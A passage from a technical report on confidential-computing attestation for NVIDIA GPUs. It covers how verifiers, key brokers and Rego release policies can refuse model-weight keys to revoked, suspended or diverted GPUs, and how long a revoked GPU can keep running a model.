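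1. Intel's client software in the virtual machine collects evidence from the processor and, through NVIDIA's driver, from the GPUs.
2. Intel verifies the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's hosted service.
3. NVIDIA checks the GPUs, including their certificate status, and returns a signed token.
4. Intel checks the certificate behind NVIDIA's token and copies the claims into the `nvgpu` section of a token of its own.
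5. The developer's broker reads Intel's token and applies its policy.

If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a token. A long delay can have the same effect, because Intel's nonce may expire before NVIDIA replies. Intel recommends that the client retry.

Intel tells customers to check `x-nvidia-overall-att-result`, the overall pass or fail result, which suggests that an Intel token can record a failure. A broker therefore can't treat the token's existence as proof that the GPUs passed. Intel's sample token also includes the detailed certificate fields for each GPU, so a broker can still see whether NVIDIA revoked a certificate and why.

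But the broker has to look for those fields in the right place. Claims for a single GPU used to be directly under `nvgpu`, while the newer multi-GPU format puts them under `claim_details`, with an entry for each device. Intel has deprecated the old request format. If a policy checked only the old location and withheld the key only when it found "revoked", it would find nothing in the newer format and release the key.

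In the sample, each GPU's certificate chain also expires on 31 December 9999, whereas the driver and VBIOS chains expire in 2027. In practice, then, a GPU's identity will never lapse on its own. If nobody checks its status, a diverted GPU could keep passing attestation for as long as the hardware works and its software stays current.

Intel also offers GPU-only attestation, but this would be a poor choice for the hospital. In that mode, Intel's Python client generates the nonce itself. Without attestation of the virtual machine, the developer has no proof that the contractor hasn't altered the client, and an altered client might resubmit old evidence from a GPU that NVIDIA has not revoked. Intel recommends composite attestation for confidential computing.

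Intel Trust Authority can instead use its local GPU verifier, which removes the call to NVIDIA's hosted attestation service but still requests reference values and OCSP status. Intel describes this as reducing the real-time dependency on NVIDIA, but does not specify how long the verifier may keep a status before requesting a new one. The local verifier also does not yet handle errors in the same way as NVIDIA's service. A developer should therefore test how each mode reports a revoked certificate and a failed status query.

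### What "independent" verification means

A developer might choose Intel to get a verifier that is independent of the company running the servers. NVIDIA's hosted service also offers that, but independence from NVIDIA itself is harder to get.

By default, Intel confirms that the result came from NVIDIA but does not examine the GPU evidence itself. If a bug in NVIDIA's service let altered firmware pass, Intel's token would also record a pass. The local verifier offers some protection against this because Intel's own component compares the measurements, but it still uses NVIDIA's reference values.

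Neither mode provides an independent check on NVIDIA's revocation decisions. If NVIDIA mistakenly revokes a GPU that the hospital's contractor bought legitimately, Intel will report that GPU as revoked. If NVIDIA hesitates to revoke diverted GPUs because an important customer has them, Intel will report them as good. Intel lacks the sales records it would need to disagree.

Using Intel also means that one more company has to pass on a revocation correctly. The `nvgpu` section of the sample token contains NVIDIA's claims without NVIDIA's signature, so the broker relies on Intel's signature to show that the copy is accurate. There is no reason to expect Intel to alter the copy deliberately, but a fault in its service could change it. The developer could guard against this by occasionally sending its own status query to NVIDIA and comparing the answers. It could also use a verifier that keeps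 NVIDIA's signed OCSP responses, which an auditor could check later without trusting the verifier.

A developer that wants to judge a GPU independently of NVIDIA needs another source of information. The claims for each GPU include a unique identifier, `ueid`, which a broker could check against a list of barred devices from a government, an industry body or the developer's own investigations. The broker could then reject a diverted GPU that NVIDIA had not revoked. A GPU that NVIDIA had revoked by mistake would still be rejected unless the developer was also willing to overrule the failed attestation.

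NVIDIA's contracts may discourage companies from building a fuller alternative. Its general software licence, last modified in May (NVIDIA, 2026), prohibits customers from using the software to develop competing products. Its terms for free research use (NVIDIA, 2025) place a similar restriction on the output of its attestation services, unless NVIDIA approves in writing. A developer checking its own customers' GPUs probably faces little risk, but a company selling a rival attestation service might need NVIDIA's permission.

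### Trustee and Google Cloud

Trustee is part of Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running packaged applications inside confidential virtual machines. Trustee combines a key broker, a verifier and a store of reference values. NVIDIA refers users to the project for advice on running Trustee in production, and Red Hat supplies a commercial version.

Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover* explains that Trustee acts as a proxy in remote mode. The application sends its evidence to Trustee, which forwards the GPU part to NVIDIA's hosted service. Trustee then applies its own policy to NVIDIA's result and releases or withholds the key. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* shows that the software selects remote mode automatically and uses version 4 of NVIDIA's API by default.

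This suits the hospital case well if the developer runs Trustee on its own network. The query to NVIDIA then never crosses the contractor's network, so the contractor cannot selectively block it. Red Hat likewise advises installing Trustee on a separate cluster in a trusted environment, though this would not help much if the contractor ran that cluster too.

In local mode, Trustee checks the GPU's measurements against values its operator entered by hand, without contacting NVIDIA. Red Hat does not discuss revocation in this mode, but without a connection the verifier cannot query a GPU's current status, so a diverted GPU with normal firmware would presumably pass. Red Hat did not support local mode in version 1.12 of its OpenShift sandboxed containers, where GPU attestation was still a preview feature. It has since announced version 1.13, which makes GPU protection on customers' own hardware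 ready for production.

The broker's settings matter even in remote mode. Red Hat's "Permissive" profile, for development and testing, allows all requests for keys, so a developer who left it on would release the key regardless of what NVIDIA reported. The "Restricted" profile, for production, enforces access rules. Red Hat lists the main GPU claims for a policy to check, including the verification status, firmware version and hardware model, but not the certificate's status. A developer who followed that list would depend on the overall result to catch a revocation.

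Google Cloud offers attestation for its confidential virtual machines, but its GPU check relies on NVIDIA's software. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* instructs customers to install NVIDIA's nvtrust library. Because the GPU driver sets up the secure session with the GPU, the document also recommends Secure Boot, which makes the machine load only signed GPU drivers. These steps help establish that the software is genuine, but they don't give the developer a second source of revocation status.

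### What customers must pass on and what NVIDIA collects

NVIDIA's product terms, last modified on 4 September (NVIDIA, 2026), set duties for customers that cache its output while supplying a product to end users. If NVIDIA revokes any of that output, these customers must "promptly" give their end users accurate and complete information, with instructions for fixing any security problem. Customers must not alter output that they present as NVIDIA's, and they must publish how often they cache it and warn that NVIDIA may update it more frequently.

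These duties would do little to enforce revocation against diverted chips. The terms set no deadline in hours or days, and they require the customer to inform its end users but not to refuse anyone a key. If the end user were the hospital's contractor, the notice would go to the holder of the diverted GPU. A company that ran a cache only for its own servers might owe no notice.

It is also unclear whether the duty covers a GPU's identity certificate. "Output" could easily mean a file of reference values or an attestation result, but the word fits less well for a certificate that NVIDIA issued when it made the GPU. An OCSP response is output, however, so a customer could reasonably treat a switch from "good" to "revoked" as a change it must pass on. A developer that buys attestation from an intermediary should ask for a contract that mentions GPU certificates and sets a deadline.

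Another clause bars customers from blocking their end users' direct use of NVIDIA's attestation. If the developer counts as an end user of someone else's service, it can still ask NVIDIA for a fresh status whenever it doubts a stored one.

The terms also cover the IP addresses and GPU certificates mentioned in the hosted service's privacy notice, along with service metadata, attestation data, SDK telemetry, names and email addresses. They list the GPU's "identity key pair" too, presumably meaning only the public key.

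The confidential-computing terms replace the data-use section of NVIDIA's general licence with a narrower one. The general section allows NVIDIA to use data to check compliance and detect fraud, which would be a natural basis for looking for diverted chips. For IP addresses and GPU identities, the narrower section lists the same purposes as the privacy notice. One of these is security, and NVIDIA could argue that it covers finding diverted GPUs, but the terms leave this unclear.

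The choice of verifier affects how much IP addresses would reveal about a chip's location. If the hospital's server contacted NVIDIA directly, NVIDIA would see an address connected with the data centre. If the request went through Intel or the developer's Trustee service, NVIDIA would normally see the intermediary's address instead. The GPU's certificate would still identify the chip, but NVIDIA would know less about where it was. Routing requests through the developer makes it harder for the contractor to interfere with the check, but removes a clue that could help NVIDIA discover the diversion.

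### API keys and whether NVIDIA can refuse service

NVIDIA's attestation services originally answered requests from anyone. In an advisory, NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 it would require an API key, a secret code that links each request to an account. It also warned that requests without keys would be rate-limited after that date, which implies that it would still answer some of them. According to Intel's guidance from June 2026, a key for NVIDIA's service is indeed optional, but requests without one have no guaranteed service level and may be throttled.

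The change also affected older software. Ten days before the deadline, NVIDIA released a version of its OCSP service that requires clients to present their keys in a different format. Users of its nvTrust tools need version 2.6.2 or later to do this.

Commercial use requires a paid licence, which comes with a service-level agreement, while the research service is free but prohibits production use. NVIDIA can cut off either kind of customer, on different grounds:

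- For paid use, the general software licence lets NVIDIA terminate the agreement with written notice if a customer breaks the law or materially breaches the terms, or if NVIDIA reasonably judges that it must do so to comply with the law. The customer normally has 30 days to correct a breach that it can correct. NVIDIA can also suspend service over unpaid bills.
- For free use, the cloud agreement that NVIDIA (2025) last modified in September of that year allows it to suspend or end a customer's access at any time and for any reason.

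The paid licence also requires customers to comply with export controls, so NVIDIA has contractual grounds to stop serving an operator who runs a verifier and exports GPUs illegally, even if NVIDIA never revokes the GPUs' certificates.

Withdrawing an API key would be a blunt way to act against a single diverted GPU. In the hospital case, the developer's broker would probably hold the key, so withdrawing it could stop the developer from releasing model keys to any customer. If the contractor had its own key for Trust Outpost, NVIDIA could withdraw it with less disruption, but the cache might keep supplying old answers for a while. A verifier without access also gets an error or no reply rather than a "revoked" status, so the model key stays safe only if the broker withholds it when verification can't be completed.

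Accounts may be more useful for detecting diversion. NVIDIA could notice that a GPU it sold to one company kept appearing in requests from another company's account. That would not prove diversion, since companies resell hardware and use contractors. An intermediary's account could also hide the actual user.

### Accelerators from other manufacturers

AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do not appear to have an equivalent public service that reports whether the manufacturer has revoked an individual chip. AMD's SEV attestation can show that a server's processor is genuine, but it does not identify a GPU attached to that server. AMD sells its GPUs to outside buyers, so it could face the same diversion problem as NVIDIA.

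Google and Amazon mostly rent out their chips from data centres they control, so they can refuse a customer access directly, without a model owner checking a certificate. If they place more chips on other companies' premises, a developer will need a way to identify each chip and check its status before applying the same rule there.

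## Writing the key-release policy for revoked, suspended and unknown GPUs

A verifier reports what it found about the hospital's GPUs, but the developer's key-release policy determines whether the server gets the model key. A rule that refuses only revoked GPUs leaves undecided what happens when NVIDIA has suspended a GPU while it looks into a sale, when the status query fails, or when the server contains a genuine GPU that the developer has no record of.

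### Who writes the policy, holds the key and runs the machines

NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture for running proprietary models on customers' hardware divides these jobs among different parties. The developer writes the policy. A "key-release authority" holds the key, enforces the policy and controls the reference values. The contractor runs the machines. By default, NVIDIA does not trust the key-release authority to administer the servers, so no single party controls both the key and the machine that receives it.

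Before the contractor launches the virtual machine, the developer uploads the key and the policy to a key-management system (KMS). The key broker, which NVIDIA treats as part of the KMS, applies that policy after the verifier examines the machine's evidence. Both the verifier and the broker follow preset settings, so a revocation blocks the key's release only if those settings take revocation into account.

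NVIDIA puts the KMS on the customer's premises, so the key is in the contractor's data centre before any GPU has passed attestation. The developer's control therefore depends on who administers the KMS there. For example, Red Hat says that a cluster administrator can open and edit the release policy in its version of Trustee with one command. A contractor with that access could replace the policy with one that approves every request, without forging any evidence. NVIDIA's threat model lists a compromised key-release administrator among the dangers that confidential computing does not cover.

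The architecture also has a version for Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a group of servers. In that version, NVIDIA has the platform operator help register the reference values. The developer should make sure that the operator's access does not extend to the release policy.

An on-site broker also makes the policy harder to update. If the developer learns of a diverted GPU and adds it to a list of barred devices, the contractor, who controls the network, could block the update. The developer could give each policy an expiry date, so that the broker stops releasing keys if no new version arrives, but the broker would then need a clock that the contractor cannot set back.

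An on-site broker lets the hospital restart its server when the connection to the developer is down. A developer whose customers don't need this would do better to run the broker itself. For customers who do need it, the developer could run the on-site broker in its own confidential virtual machine, or keep the key in a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant device for storing keys) that only the developer administers.

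For the same kind of deployment, Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (September 2026) recommends obtaining attestation of the machine and provenance (a record of who built a component and how) for whatever the machine loads before anyone releases weights, keys or data. It also advises organisations to identify the party responsible for each release decision. In the hospital case, the developer would decide about the weights and the hospital about its patients' records.

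Microsoft warns that disconnected sites cannot rely on live revocation. It recommends deferring a risky operation or checking again when the hardware cannot provide acceptable evidence. Under that advice, if the hospital lost its connection, the broker would wait for a fresh GPU status before releasing the key. Microsoft treats release as a renewable lease, but it does not discuss revoking individual GPUs or specify how old a status may be, so the developer has to set the maximum age.

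### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released a specification that makes it harder to change a policy on site. Its Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) is a file that identifies a set of weights and contains the conditions for decrypting them. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains that the policy is signed by both the model's builder and the custodian, which operates the key-release service. The broker also stores the identity of the manifest it should follow, so a requester cannot substitute another validly signed manifest.

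With WCM, the contractor could not rewrite the conditions alone, because a changed manifest would need the developer's signature. But if the contractor ran the broker, it might replace the broker's software with a version that ignored the manifest, so the developer would still have to control the broker or attest it.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the broker checks certificate chains, signatures, revocation status and freshness before it releases the key. The policy specifies the required platform evidence and the approved measurements of the serving software. Siddique does not describe a list of named GPUs, so a diverted GPU that NVIDIA had not revoked would presumably pass.

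OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers. The public demonstration only runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it, the broker released the key for the approved software measurement and refused it for a changed one. The software also passed all 91 checks in its test suite, but the checks use synthetic root certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. The demonstration therefore provides no evidence on whether a WCM broker would refuse a real GPU with a revoked certificate.

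### Revoked GPUs, suspended GPUs and missing answers

A permanent revocation should always block the key's release. If NVIDIA has revoked the wrong GPU, the hospital needs NVIDIA to correct its records, because every other broker that checks the status will refuse the GPU too.

Suspension is a harder case. If developers withhold keys during an investigation, the hospital loses a system its staff rely on, even though NVIDIA may conclude that the sale was legitimate. The weights are also no less safe on a suspended GPU, unless NVIDIA suspended it over a security fault. But if developers ignore suspensions, a diverted chip stays useful for as long as the investigation lasts, and the suspended status does not include an end date.

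The best compromise is probably to refuse to release the key by default, but let a named person approve an exception for one GPU until a fixed date. The exception should apply only while the revocation reason is *certificateHold*, so that it lapses if NVIDIA makes the revocation permanent.

The policy also has to cover status queries that get no valid answer. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for the system to fail closed when evidence, reference values, policy or collateral "do not match". This rule clearly covers a "revoked" answer, but it may not cover a missing answer, which is not exactly a mismatch.

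NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* gives the broker three outcomes to report: release, deny and dependency error. Only "release" should deliver the key. Reporting the other two separately lets the contractor's staff know that they can retry after a dependency error but will have to contact the developer or NVIDIA about a denial.

### Three kinds of unknown GPU

"Unknown" could describe a GPU whose certificate the issuer does not recognise, a GPU that has a good certificate but is absent from the developer's list, or a GPU that cannot attest at all. Each case can have an innocent explanation.

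| GPU | Case for refusing | Case for allowing | Case for escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer does not recognise its certificate | Nothing confirms that the certificate is still in force | The fault may be in the query or in NVIDIA's records | NVIDIA can look up the certificate and correct its records |
| Its certificate is good, but the developer has not listed it | It could be a diverted GPU that NVIDIA has not discovered | NVIDIA vouches for it, and repairs regularly bring in new GPUs | Sales records could show where it came from |
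| It cannot attest | The developer cannot confirm its identity or that it will protect the weights | The hospital may have bought it legitimately, before GPUs had this feature | Someone may have left confidential-computing mode off by mistake |

The broker should refuse the key and alert someone if the issuer does not recognise a GPU's certificate. A GPU whose certificate chain NVIDIA signed should be in NVIDIA's records, so an "unknown" answer more often indicates a misdirected query than a suspicious chip. If all eight GPUs in a server return "unknown", the query is probably wrong, whereas one "unknown" and seven "good" answers suggest a problem with that one GPU's record. The policy should check the OCSP field to identify unknown certificates, because NVIDIA uses "invalid" in the certificate-status field for both invalid and unknown certificates.

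How to treat an unlisted GPU depends on what the developer wants to prevent. A genuine GPU in confidential-computing mode protects the weights equally well whether or not it is on a list, so a developer concerned only about theft could release the key to it. A developer that wants to keep its model off diverted chips should withhold the key until someone has checked the GPU's history. It would need enough staff to check quickly, or a routine repair could keep the hospital offline for days.

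A GPU that cannot attest should never receive the key to confidential weights. Even if the purchase was legitimate, the developer would have no proof that the GPU could keep the weights from the contractor. The developer could still serve the hospital from its own data centre if the hospital were willing to send its data there.

One such GPU can also prevent the others from attesting. Intel warns that its C client returns an error if any GPU in the system has an unsupported architecture. The contractor may have to remove an old card before the eight newer GPUs can attest.

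### Blocklists and allowlists

A key-release policy can use a blocklist, which admits every GPU not listed, or an allowlist, which admits only listed GPUs. Checking certificate status amounts to using a blocklist that NVIDIA maintains. This takes the developer little work and lets a replacement GPU pass immediately, but a diverted GPU also passes until NVIDIA discovers the diversion and decides to act.

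With an allowlist, the developer records the identifier of each GPU it has approved for a customer. This is a good defence against later changes to the hardware. If the contractor bought a second server with diverted GPUs and tried to run the hospital's licensed model on it, the broker would refuse to release the key, even though every certificate was valid.

But an allowlist excludes the diverted GPU only if somebody compares the GPUs' identifiers with sales records before approving them. If the developer asks the contractor for the identifiers of its eight GPUs and approves them all without this check, the diverted GPU will be on the allowlist. The same happens if the developer records whichever GPUs attest on the first day.

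Mistakes are also easier to notice on an allowlist than on a blocklist. If a clerk mistypes a barred GPU's identifier on a blocklist, the GPU passes and nobody notices. The same mistake on an allowlist stops a legitimate GPU, and the hospital using it complains within the hour. Allowlists may therefore be less popular with customers, even where they work better.

An allowlist cannot replace the status check, because NVIDIA may revoke a GPU months after the developer approved it. For a valuable model, the developer should require that a GPU both have a good certificate and be on the allowlist. For a less valuable model with thousands of customers, the developer may be able to maintain only the status check.

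Neither method can detect a stolen signing key. As Pogorelec notes about WCM, a valid signature does not show whether an attacker has extracted the key from the hardware. Someone who extracted an approved GPU's key could impersonate that GPU.

### Refusing a diverted GPU that NVIDIA has not revoked

A developer may learn about a diverted GPU before NVIDIA revokes it, perhaps from a court filing, a customs authority or its own records. The developer can then add the GPU to its own blocklist. This is technically easy because Intel includes the GPU's identifier, the `ueid`, among the claims that a policy can use, but getting the right identifier may be harder.

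An invoice or customs record would normally give the serial number printed on a card or server, but the attestation token contains the `ueid`, and an OCSP query uses a certificate's serial number. The developer needs a table that links the printed serial number to the `ueid`, and NVIDIA is the obvious source. The developer could also build a table for its own customers by having someone it trusts read the label on each GPU and attest the GPU on delivery. This second table would not help with a government's list of missing serial numbers if the developer had never seen those GPUs.

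The developer also needs customer data to judge whether a GPU is in the right place. This would include at least the original buyer, the country and use that the terms of sale allowed, and any resale that NVIDIA approved. The contractor's invoice is not enough, because the contractor bought through a reseller and even an accurate invoice could omit an earlier diversion.

NVIDIA may be reluctant to share its customer list with an AI developer. It could instead give the developer a yes or no on whether its records allow a given GPU to be at a given organisation in a given country. This would reveal nothing about other buyers. NVIDIA does not appear to offer such a service.

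Without NVIDIA's help, the developer can still monitor the key requests it receives for a GPU that moves from one customer's account to another. A resale could explain the move, so the developer should ask what happened before barring the GPU.

### Tying the GPUs to the virtual machine

A list of approved GPUs is useful only if those GPUs are the ones that will run the model. Suppose the contractor has one server with legitimate GPUs and another with diverted ones. It starts a virtual machine on the second server and forwards the nonce to the first, where the legitimate GPUs sign fresh reports. The nonce only rules out old reports, so a broker that checked the processor's evidence and the GPUs' evidence separately would find both valid and send the key to the server with the diverted GPUs.

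To prevent this, the developer's approved software must collect the GPU evidence inside the virtual machine that will receive the key. The driver there must also set up its encrypted session with the same GPUs that signed the reports. The processor's evidence shows that the approved software is running and can cover the GPU evidence too. In a sample Trustee token from Red Hat (2026), the GPU evidence appears among the runtime data in the processor's section. If the processor's signature covers that data, the contractor cannot swap in another GPU's report afterwards.

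*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard format from engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, defines a claim that would make this connection explicit. The claim, `ear_all_submods_bound`, indicates whether all the attested components are provably bound to each other. It can be "true", "false" or "unknown", and the verifier may omit it. A broker should release the key only when the value is "true".

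The draft also expects the relying party to release secrets only if every component in the attestation passes. The machine must block any GPU added later, because the result covers only the components present when the machine attested. Otherwise, the contractor could attest with seven good GPUs and add the diverted one after the key arrived.

The draft would also let a broker see which certificate in a GPU's chain NVIDIA had revoked, which the current claims do not show. The sample token that Kostal and colleagues published in May lists the certificates separately, each with its own status and revocation reason.

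But the draft covers machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and it assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data directly over connections such as NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed link between GPUs. A large model that needs all eight of the hospital's GPUs would probably use such a link. The developer would then need some other assurance that the link connects only GPUs that have passed attestation.

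The last step is to make sure that only this virtual machine can read the model key. In both WCM and the draft, the virtual machine includes a temporary public key in its attestation, and the broker encrypts the model key with it. The matching private key never leaves the virtual machine, so anyone who relays the messages sees only encrypted data.

### What the default policies check

Trustee and Intel Trust Authority both use Rego, a policy language in which a rule is true only when all its conditions hold. Neither product's documented default policy has a separate rule for GPU revocation. The following table, which also includes NVIDIA's suggestions, draws on Confidential Containers' *Policies*, Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024), NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* and Red Hat's documentation.

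| Policy | What it requires | Own test for GPU revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Trustee's default | Evidence from any real confidential-computing hardware | None |
| Trustee's basic "affirming" example | A good result for the processor | None, and it ignores the GPU's result |
| Red Hat's "Restricted" profile | Good results for the processor and the GPU | None; it relies on NVIDIA's service |
| Intel's built-in default | Evidence that Intel can verify | None documented |
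| NVIDIA's validated profile | Good results for the processor's security level and the GPU's reference values | None mentioned |
| NVIDIA's example for its SDK | The device is a GPU and has a measurement result | None |

Red Hat's profile is the safest of the Trustee defaults in the table. It should refuse a revoked GPU if NVIDIA's service reports the revocation as a failure and Trustee passes that failure on. But it would not refuse an unlisted GPU. In Red Hat's sample token, the GPU's overall status is "affirming" although its "instance-identity" score is 0, outside the range of 2 to 31 that counts as affirming, so the default evidently does not require the verifier to recognise the individual GPU.

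Intel leaves more to its customers and warns them never to rely solely on the default policy, which checks whether evidence can pass verification but not whether the machine is trustworthy. Even when a customer writes a stricter policy, Intel still issues a token if the machine fails it, unless the request sets `PolicyMustMatch`. The broker therefore has to check that the token lists the right policy under `policy_ids_matched`.

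Checking that `policy_ids_unmatched` is absent is not enough, because Intel also omits that field when a request specifies no policy. If the contractor could send such a request, the token would contain no sign of failure.

One sample policy in Intel's guide to GPU attestation requires `x-nvidia-cert-status` to be "valid" for every GPU, which would exclude a revoked one. Several others check only the overall result and a few properties such as the driver version. A developer who used one of those policies alone would depend on the overall result to catch a revocation, though Intel describes most of the examples as fragments for customers to combine.

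Some published examples also contain mistakes. NVIDIA's policy checks the measurement result with only the expression `result.measres`. Rego treats any string as true, so "comparison-fail" would pass just as "success" does. One of Intel's older GPU examples requires the measurement-match claim to be false, which would reject a healthy GPU. Before using any example, a developer should test it on both a token that should pass and one that should fail.

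### A policy for an eight-GPU server

The Trustee policy below combines a certificate check, an allowlist for the hospital and a blocklist that applies across all the developer's customers. It assumes that NVIDIA's version 3.0 claims appear directly under each GPU's evidence, which the developer should confirm with a real token. The identifiers are placeholders.

```rego
package policy
import rego.v1

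default allow = false

approved := {"id-0", "id-1", "id-2", "id-3",
             "id-4", "id-5", "id-6", "id-7"}
barred := {"id-99"}

gpus := {name: gpu |
    some name, gpu in input.submods
    startswith(name, "gpu")
}

ids := {gpu["ear.veraison.annotated-evidence"].ueid |
    some gpu in gpus
}

gpu_ok(gpu) if {
    gpu["ear.status"] == "affirming"
    claims := gpu["ear.veraison.annotated-evidence"]
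    chain := claims["x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain"]
    chain["x-nvidia-cert-status"] == "valid"
    chain["x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-status"] == "good"
    chain["x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-response-valid"] == true
    chain["x-nvidia-cert-ocsp-nonce-matches"] == true
    claims.ueid in approved
    not claims.ueid in barred
}

allow if {
    input.submods.cpu0["ear.status"] == "affirming"
    count(gpus) == 8
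    count(ids) == 8
    every gpu in gpus { gpu_ok(gpu) }
}
```

The policy refuses to release the key by default. The last rule allows release only if the processor passes, the token contains eight GPUs with eight different identifiers, and each GPU satisfies `gpu_ok`. A complete policy would also cover the switches that connect the GPUs, which have their own certificates.

Suppose NVIDIA suspends the sixth GPU, `gpu5`, and the server restarts. The other seven GPUs satisfy `gpu_ok`, but the OCSP status for `gpu5` is "revoked" with *certificateHold* as the reason. `gpu_ok` therefore fails for `gpu5`, so the `every` condition fails and the server gets no key.

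NVIDIA's service might instead return an error for `gpu5` without the detailed claims. The policy would still refuse to release the key, because Rego does not treat a comparison with a missing field as true. It would also refuse if the entry for `gpu5` were missing, because the count would then be seven.

The contractor could then restart the virtual machine with only the seven good GPUs. This policy would refuse again because it requires eight. The developer could change both counts to allow seven, which would let the hospital keep working while the suspended GPU sat idle. That seems reasonable if the model fits on seven GPUs and the machine blocks GPUs from being added later. As of May 2026, however, the Red Hat product allowed only one confidential GPU per pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers), so each GPU would need a separate request and only the suspended GPU's request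 would fail.

Requiring all eight GPUs to pass makes suspensions more disruptive. If a fraction *p* of GPUs is suspended and the suspensions are independent, the probability that an eight-GPU server contains at least one suspended GPU is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸. With 1 per cent of GPUs suspended, about 7.7 per cent of servers would fail. But diverted GPUs probably arrive together in whole servers, which would concentrate the suspensions in fewer machines.

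When NVIDIA lifts the suspension, the status returns to "good" and the next request succeeds without any change to the policy. If the developer had also added the GPU to `barred`, someone would have to remember to remove it.

The identifiers in the lists must exactly match those in the token, and their format can vary. Intel's sample tokens give each `ueid` as a 48-digit number, while the sample from Kostal and colleagues uses a short string of letters and digits. If an update changed the format, the allowlist would refuse every GPU, which the developer would soon notice, but the blocklist would match no GPUs and so block none.

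Trustee's `verbose_token` setting may also interfere with this policy. NVIDIA recommends setting it to false because a virtual machine with many GPUs can produce a token too large for the limits on web requests. The name suggests that the shorter token omits detailed claims, possibly including those that `gpu_ok` reads. If those claims are missing, the policy would refuse every request. To avoid this, the developer could move the certificate and identity checks into Trustee's attestation policy, which runs earlier and produces the scores in the token. That policy could set "instance-identity" to an affirming value only for an approved GPU with a good certificate, and the release policy could check that score.

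The policy returns only a yes or no, so the developer has to arrange escalation separately. In an example from NVIDIA, Trustee returns "Access denied by policy" to a refused client, without a reason. If the developer's own log records the GPU's identifier, certificate status and the reason for any revocation, the developer can tell the hospital which GPU failed and whether to contact NVIDIA.

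## How long a revoked GPU can keep running a model

In the hospital case, the diverted GPU kept running the model for a week after NVIDIA revoked the GPU's certificate. The developer's broker had released the key before the revocation, and it cannot take back a key that is already in a server's memory. The broker refused the key only when the server restarted at the end of that week.

### Why the check happens only when a server requests the key

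NVIDIA's documented key-release sequence ends when the model begins to accept traffic, with no later attestation. By then the server has the decrypted weights and needs nothing more from the broker, so revoking a GPU does not stop the model from running.

The same limit applies if the developer disables the model key itself. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* lists a test of this in which decryption should fail "during boot or startup". A server that had already started would presumably keep serving the model.

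Restarting the virtual machine leads to a new key request, but resetting a GPU may not. If the virtual machine still holds the key, it could reload the weights without contacting the broker. The developer can prevent this by having its software attest again before it reloads the weights onto a GPU.

A contractor who suspects that NVIDIA has revoked a GPU therefore has a reason to avoid restarts and any security updates that require them. But the contractor could not install a new version of the model if the developer encrypted it with a new key. The diverted GPU would be stuck with the old version, which would matter more as newer models improved.

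### The four parts of the delay

The delay runs from NVIDIA's decision to revoke a GPU until the GPU stops running the model. It has four parts:

- *P*, publication: the time from the decision until NVIDIA's responder stops signing "good" answers for the GPU.
- *C*, status age: the greatest age at which the verifier will still use a "good" answer.
- *T*, token lifetime: how long the broker will accept an attestation token after the verifier issues it.
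- *L*, key lease: how long the server may use the key before it must attest again.

The worst-case delay, *D*, is their sum:

*D* = *P* + *C* + *T* + *L*

A revoked GPU can keep running a model longest when the responder signs a last "good" answer just before the revocation takes effect in its records. The verifier then uses that answer just before it becomes too old, the server presents the resulting token just before it expires, and the broker grants a full lease.

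The sum is too high when some of these periods overlap, as they do when a responder signs answers in advance. *RFC 9919*, by Ito, Wilson and colleagues, defines a version of OCSP for very large systems, in which a responder can sign an answer once and distribute it many times. In its example, an answer is valid for two days from 19 March 2023, so a client that requests it on 20 March receives an answer with one day left. If the issuer revoked the certificate an hour after signing that answer, the responder might go on distributing "good" for most of the two days, but every copy would expire at the same moment. Counting two days for publication and another two for caching would double the true figure. *P* therefore ends when the responder stops signing "good" answers, even if it is still distributing old ones.

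The developer can also deliberately make these periods overlap. If the lease starts when the verifier issues the token, instead of when the broker releases the key, the token's lifetime falls within the lease and the worst case is *P* + *C* + *L*. If the lease must also end when the status answer expires, the worst case is only *P* + *C*. But NVIDIA's claims do not include the times in the OCSP answer, so the broker would need a copy of that answer to set the limit.

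### Documented figures for status answers and tokens

NVIDIA does not appear to document how soon a revocation reaches its responder, so any value for *P* is an assumption.

NVIDIA's sample OCSP response is valid for 24 hours, but it concerns a certificate for reference values. According to NVIDIA, the same service has covered the H100's device, driver and VBIOS certificates since July 2023. But the device certificates have a different issuer from the driver and VBIOS certificates, and the responses for them could have a different validity period. The documentation does not seem to say how long responses for device certificates are valid.

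A developer can find out how long the responder's answers stay valid by querying it about a GPU the developer owns and subtracting the "This Update" time from the "Next Update" time. Repeating the query a few hours later would show whether the responder signs a new answer for each request or reuses an old one. In NVIDIA's sample, the responder signed the answer in the same second that the validity period began, which suggests that it signs on request but does not prove it.

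If device certificates also get 24 hours, that is fairly short. The rules for web certificates in *4.9.9 On-line revocation/status checking availability* allow anything from eight hours to ten days.

The sample also includes the certificate for the responder's own signing key, which was valid for three years, until 31 October 2026. An extension in that certificate exempts it from revocation checks by clients. Ito and colleagues recommend this extension but say that such certificates should be relatively short-lived. Someone who stole a responder's key could sign false "good" answers until the key's certificate expired, and limiting the age of answers would not stop them.

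Published token lifetimes vary widely. Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026) includes a sample token for a processor and its GPUs that expires five minutes after Intel issues it. The sample for an AMD processor in Microsoft's *Examples of an attestation token* lasts eight hours. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* describes a default token that software in the virtual machine fetches every hour. Intel's and Microsoft's figures come from single examples and may not be fixed limits.

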